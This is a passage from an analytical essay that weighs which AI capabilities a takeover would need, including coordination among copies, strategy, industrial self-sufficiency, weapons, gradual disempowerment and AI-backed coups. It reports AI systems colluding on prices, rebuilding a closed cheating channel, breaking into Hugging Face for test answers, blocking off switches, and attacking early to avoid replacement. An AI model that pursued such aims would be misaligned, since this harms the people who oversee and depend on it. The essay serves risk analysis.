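*Superintelligence 8* contains an argument for a similar conclusion. Bostrom asked how capable a patient, internally united agent with no opponents would have to be to eventually gain control of much of the accessible universe. Human intelligence appears to be enough. If so, humans fall short because they have opponents and can't agree among themselves, not because they lack ability. An AI that could unite its own copies and divide its opponents might not need to be exceptional at much else.

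Grace also questioned Bostrom's view that humans owe their dominance to slightly better general intelligence. That dominance might instead have come from a narrower improvement in how humans store and pass on information. If so, the most dangerous thing about AIs could be how well they share what they learn, and testing a single copy of a model would not measure that.

Greenblatt thinks AIs could be much better than people at running large conspiracies, because they wouldn't have to recruit humans who might betray them. AIs have already shown small signs of such coordination. The pricing agents tested by Fish and colleagues kept prices high without communicating, and some of OpenAI's models rebuilt a shared channel for cheating days after staff had closed it. Neither group had to keep a secret from someone looking for it.

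Strategy deserves a high place on the list, even though testers can barely measure it. People with mediocre resources have taken over countries by finding the right allies, and an AI might do the same. Still, even a brilliant plan doesn't help an AI that has no money, computers or allies. One member of Grace's group thought that human-level strategy would be enough to make use of the other superpowers, and couldn't picture superhuman strategy except as superhuman skill at more specific things.

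### Factories and weapons

Cotra emphasizes the physical work that keeps AI running. She points out in Planned Obsolescence that AIs would also shut themselves down if they killed everyone before they could maintain their own power stations and chip factories. An AI that tried to take over soon would therefore have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and people could watch for those steps.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. In a conversation, she and Timothy B. Lee discuss how far that number could fall. If AIs needed only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough for a takeover. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track the number over time. This would usefully complement skill tests, because the number could fall if companies installed more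 robots, even while models' scores stayed the same.

Lee expects it to fall slowly. He puts the chance that AI will become self-sufficient within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. Six years ago he wrote about sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Many jobs also need someone in a particular place, such as a mine in Chile or the top of a telephone pole. Much of what chip workers know isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks.

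Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and that more intelligent AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. Lee knows more about how often promising robots disappoint, but his examples come from a time when robots' brains were much worse.

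Even if Lee is right, an AI that needed human workers could still take over, as Cotra accepts. Kings depended on farmers without being controlled by them. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society of people who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces, at least a decade before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a peaceful version, in which AIs direct human labourers, as the first stage of rapid industrial growth, with robot factories coming later. The need for workers is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon exterminate humanity, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could take control.

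An AI that could invent far better weapons than anyone else's might not need to earn money, win allies or wait for people to trust it, because it would have military power without them. Greenblatt considers this route pretty plausible for a very superhuman AI. He also describes a route in which AIs build up some industry of their own and then use biological weapons. That route might require only human-level ability, together with great speed and coordination.

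But he asks whether those AIs could keep going afterwards, with so few people left to maintain things. Weapons of mass killing are a shortcut only for an AI that has already dealt with Cotra's problem. An AI could threaten to use them instead, but that would reveal its intentions and give humans time to respond.

Humans might also supply the weapons. Greenblatt imagines the United States and China each building a vast robot army to keep up with the other, and AIs then taking command of both. It is hard to design an off switch that both works from a distance and resists every attempt by the AIs to block or tamper with it. No test of a model's skill at designing weapons would warn of such a coup, because engineers would have designed the robots openly and with government money.

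### Is a lack of skill what prevents a takeover?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people have confused skill with power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they split the "slippery" concept of intelligence into capability (what a system can do) and power. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect that people and organisations will keep control even in a world with advanced AI, and that a growing share of human work will be working with AI and controlling it.

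They also expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products people build with it, and its spread through society. A language model is an invention, for example, and a code editor that uses it is a product. He points out that tests of a model don't show whether products based on it are useful. The same reasoning applies to danger, because a model can have an alarming score long before anyone gives it control of something important, and people can decide not to give it that control.

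dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, explains the difference from the more common view. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable model will be a more powerful one, so they concentrate on keeping it under control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't take the step from capability to power for granted, and look for safety in the institutions and rules that affect it. But dkalish also expects profit and the race between the United States and China to speed up adoption.

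*AI is Not Normal Technology* rightly objects that a change can be gradual and still be unlike anything that came before, but this doesn't show that people would lose control. Cotra replies more directly that adoption may be fastest where it is most dangerous. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary skills. AI companies face little regulation and are already automating as much of their own research as they can.

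An AI that breaks into a system doesn't have to wait for the system's owner to adopt it, as happened at Hugging Face. But the models behind that break-in gained some test answers and no lasting power, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose influence over the systems that run society through the slow adoption of AI alone, without any single transformative advance or any openly hostile AI. Governments and companies care about what people want partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and support. If AI provided most of the work and the tax revenue, they would have less reason to care. Each step could be a sensible decision to use a cheaper system, so humans could lose influence without any skill test showing that an AI had a dangerous ability.

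*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and notes that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If AI stopped improving today, it would probably not replace enough people to make human support unnecessary. Gradual disempowerment may not need one exceptional skill, but it seems to need AI that is competent at a very large number of ordinary jobs. People would also have years to change course, so those who find this scenario plausible have to explain why nobody would do so.

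Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point about access. They treat a system's effective power as

effective power = F(skill, autonomy, resources, authority, coordination; surroundings),

where authority means the decisions people have delegated to the system, and surroundings include institutions and safeguards. They don't specify F, so nobody can calculate the result. The formula is useful mainly because a skill test measures only one of the terms. A mediocre system that can move a bank's money without approval may have more power than a brilliant one that can only answer questions.

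Wide deployment can make modest systems dangerous too. Suppose ten hospitals use unrelated systems, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all ten fail together is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

so it will practically never happen. If all ten hospitals use the same model, and it fails everywhere under the same conditions, the chance is 1%. No AI has to plan such a failure. But Sienicki and Sienicki are careful to add that this doesn't show that moderately capable systems could cause a permanent catastrophe. Hospitals can go back to paper, and a takeover story has to explain why people couldn't recover.

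### The adversarial collaboration

In 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI risk could resolve their disagreement by working together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, they recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters," people with exceptional records of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

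| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
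| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The forecasts are medians. The groups hardly converged, and many participants who did change their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, which the researchers took as moderate evidence that the disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

Both groups were about equally sure that "powerful AI," defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would exist by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans 405 years earlier than the sceptics did. Much of the dispute is therefore about how skill leads to power, so better measurements of skill can settle only part of it.

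The participants identified one test result that mattered to both sides: whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

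Even so, the researchers expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents. This is an average over the possible answers, so a large reaction to a surprising answer may barely affect it. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12%, thinks there is a 1% chance of an alarming result, and would raise the estimate to 3% after seeing one. That would be a 25-fold increase, but it would add only about 0.03 percentage points to the average change.

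Most other questions about capabilities were less useful, as were questions about AI's near-term economic effects. The sceptics' best questions tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power, while the concerned group's were mostly about progress in alignment. Evidence that changed one group's views would therefore often not change the other's.

The groups also started from different general views. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often been fatal for others, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. One reader suggested that the concerned group relied on longer arguments because it was predicting a break with the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of which side needs them.

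These findings call for caution because the sample was only 22 people, and the organisers chose them for their disagreement. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants. The study also predates most of the available test results, and some participants might answer differently today. An existential catastrophe also isn't quite the same as a takeover.

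### Why the rankings differ

How highly people rank AI research among these skills depends mostly on how fast they expect AI to progress. In early 2025, Greenblatt's median guess was that the first year of fully automated research would make AI methods 100,000 to a million times as efficient. At the cautious end of his range, progress would be barely faster than before, because research would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If his median guess is right, a company's tests of hacking or persuasion could be out of date within weeks. If progress is slow, an AI would have to operate for years among people who could test and replace it, so the ability to earn money and keep people's trust would matter more.

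People also disagree about how humans would respond to a failed attempt. Optimists expect it to lead to stricter rules, better security and more safety research, making each later attempt harder. If other AIs helped with the defence, an AI's skill compared with theirs would matter more than its absolute skill. An AI might also attack too early because a successor with different goals could otherwise replace it.

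Greenblatt hopes that AIs will have to reveal their intentions early like this, but worries that people would explain away anything short of a disaster. OpenAI's record gives support to both the hope and the worry. It began rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in, but weeks earlier it had fixed the immediate flaws behind its models' cheating and resumed training. An AI would have to be excellent at avoiding detection if people usually respond well to what they detect, but could be clumsy and still succeed if they don't.

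People disagree about whether an AI would need physical control partly because they have different outcomes in mind. Some of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that there would be a long tail of tasks only humans could do. This is a good argument against expecting early extinction, but a weaker one against a takeover in which an AI gives humans orders, because persuasion and strategy would then matter more than robotics.

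Finally, the AI might not act alone. In episode 46 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson discusses coups that humans carry out with AI's help. A head of government might use AI systems that are loyal to one person, or someone at an AI company might secretly build such loyalty into systems that other people rely on. Coup leaders ordinarily have to persuade soldiers and officials to go along, but obedient AIs could make many of those people unnecessary.

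If the human stayed in charge, this would be a human seizure of power rather than an AI takeover, though the AIs might later stop obeying. Either way, an AI backed by a president or chief executive would already have money, computers and legal authority. It could do without several of the skills an AI acting alone would need, so a developer that tested only for solo takeover could set its thresholds too high.
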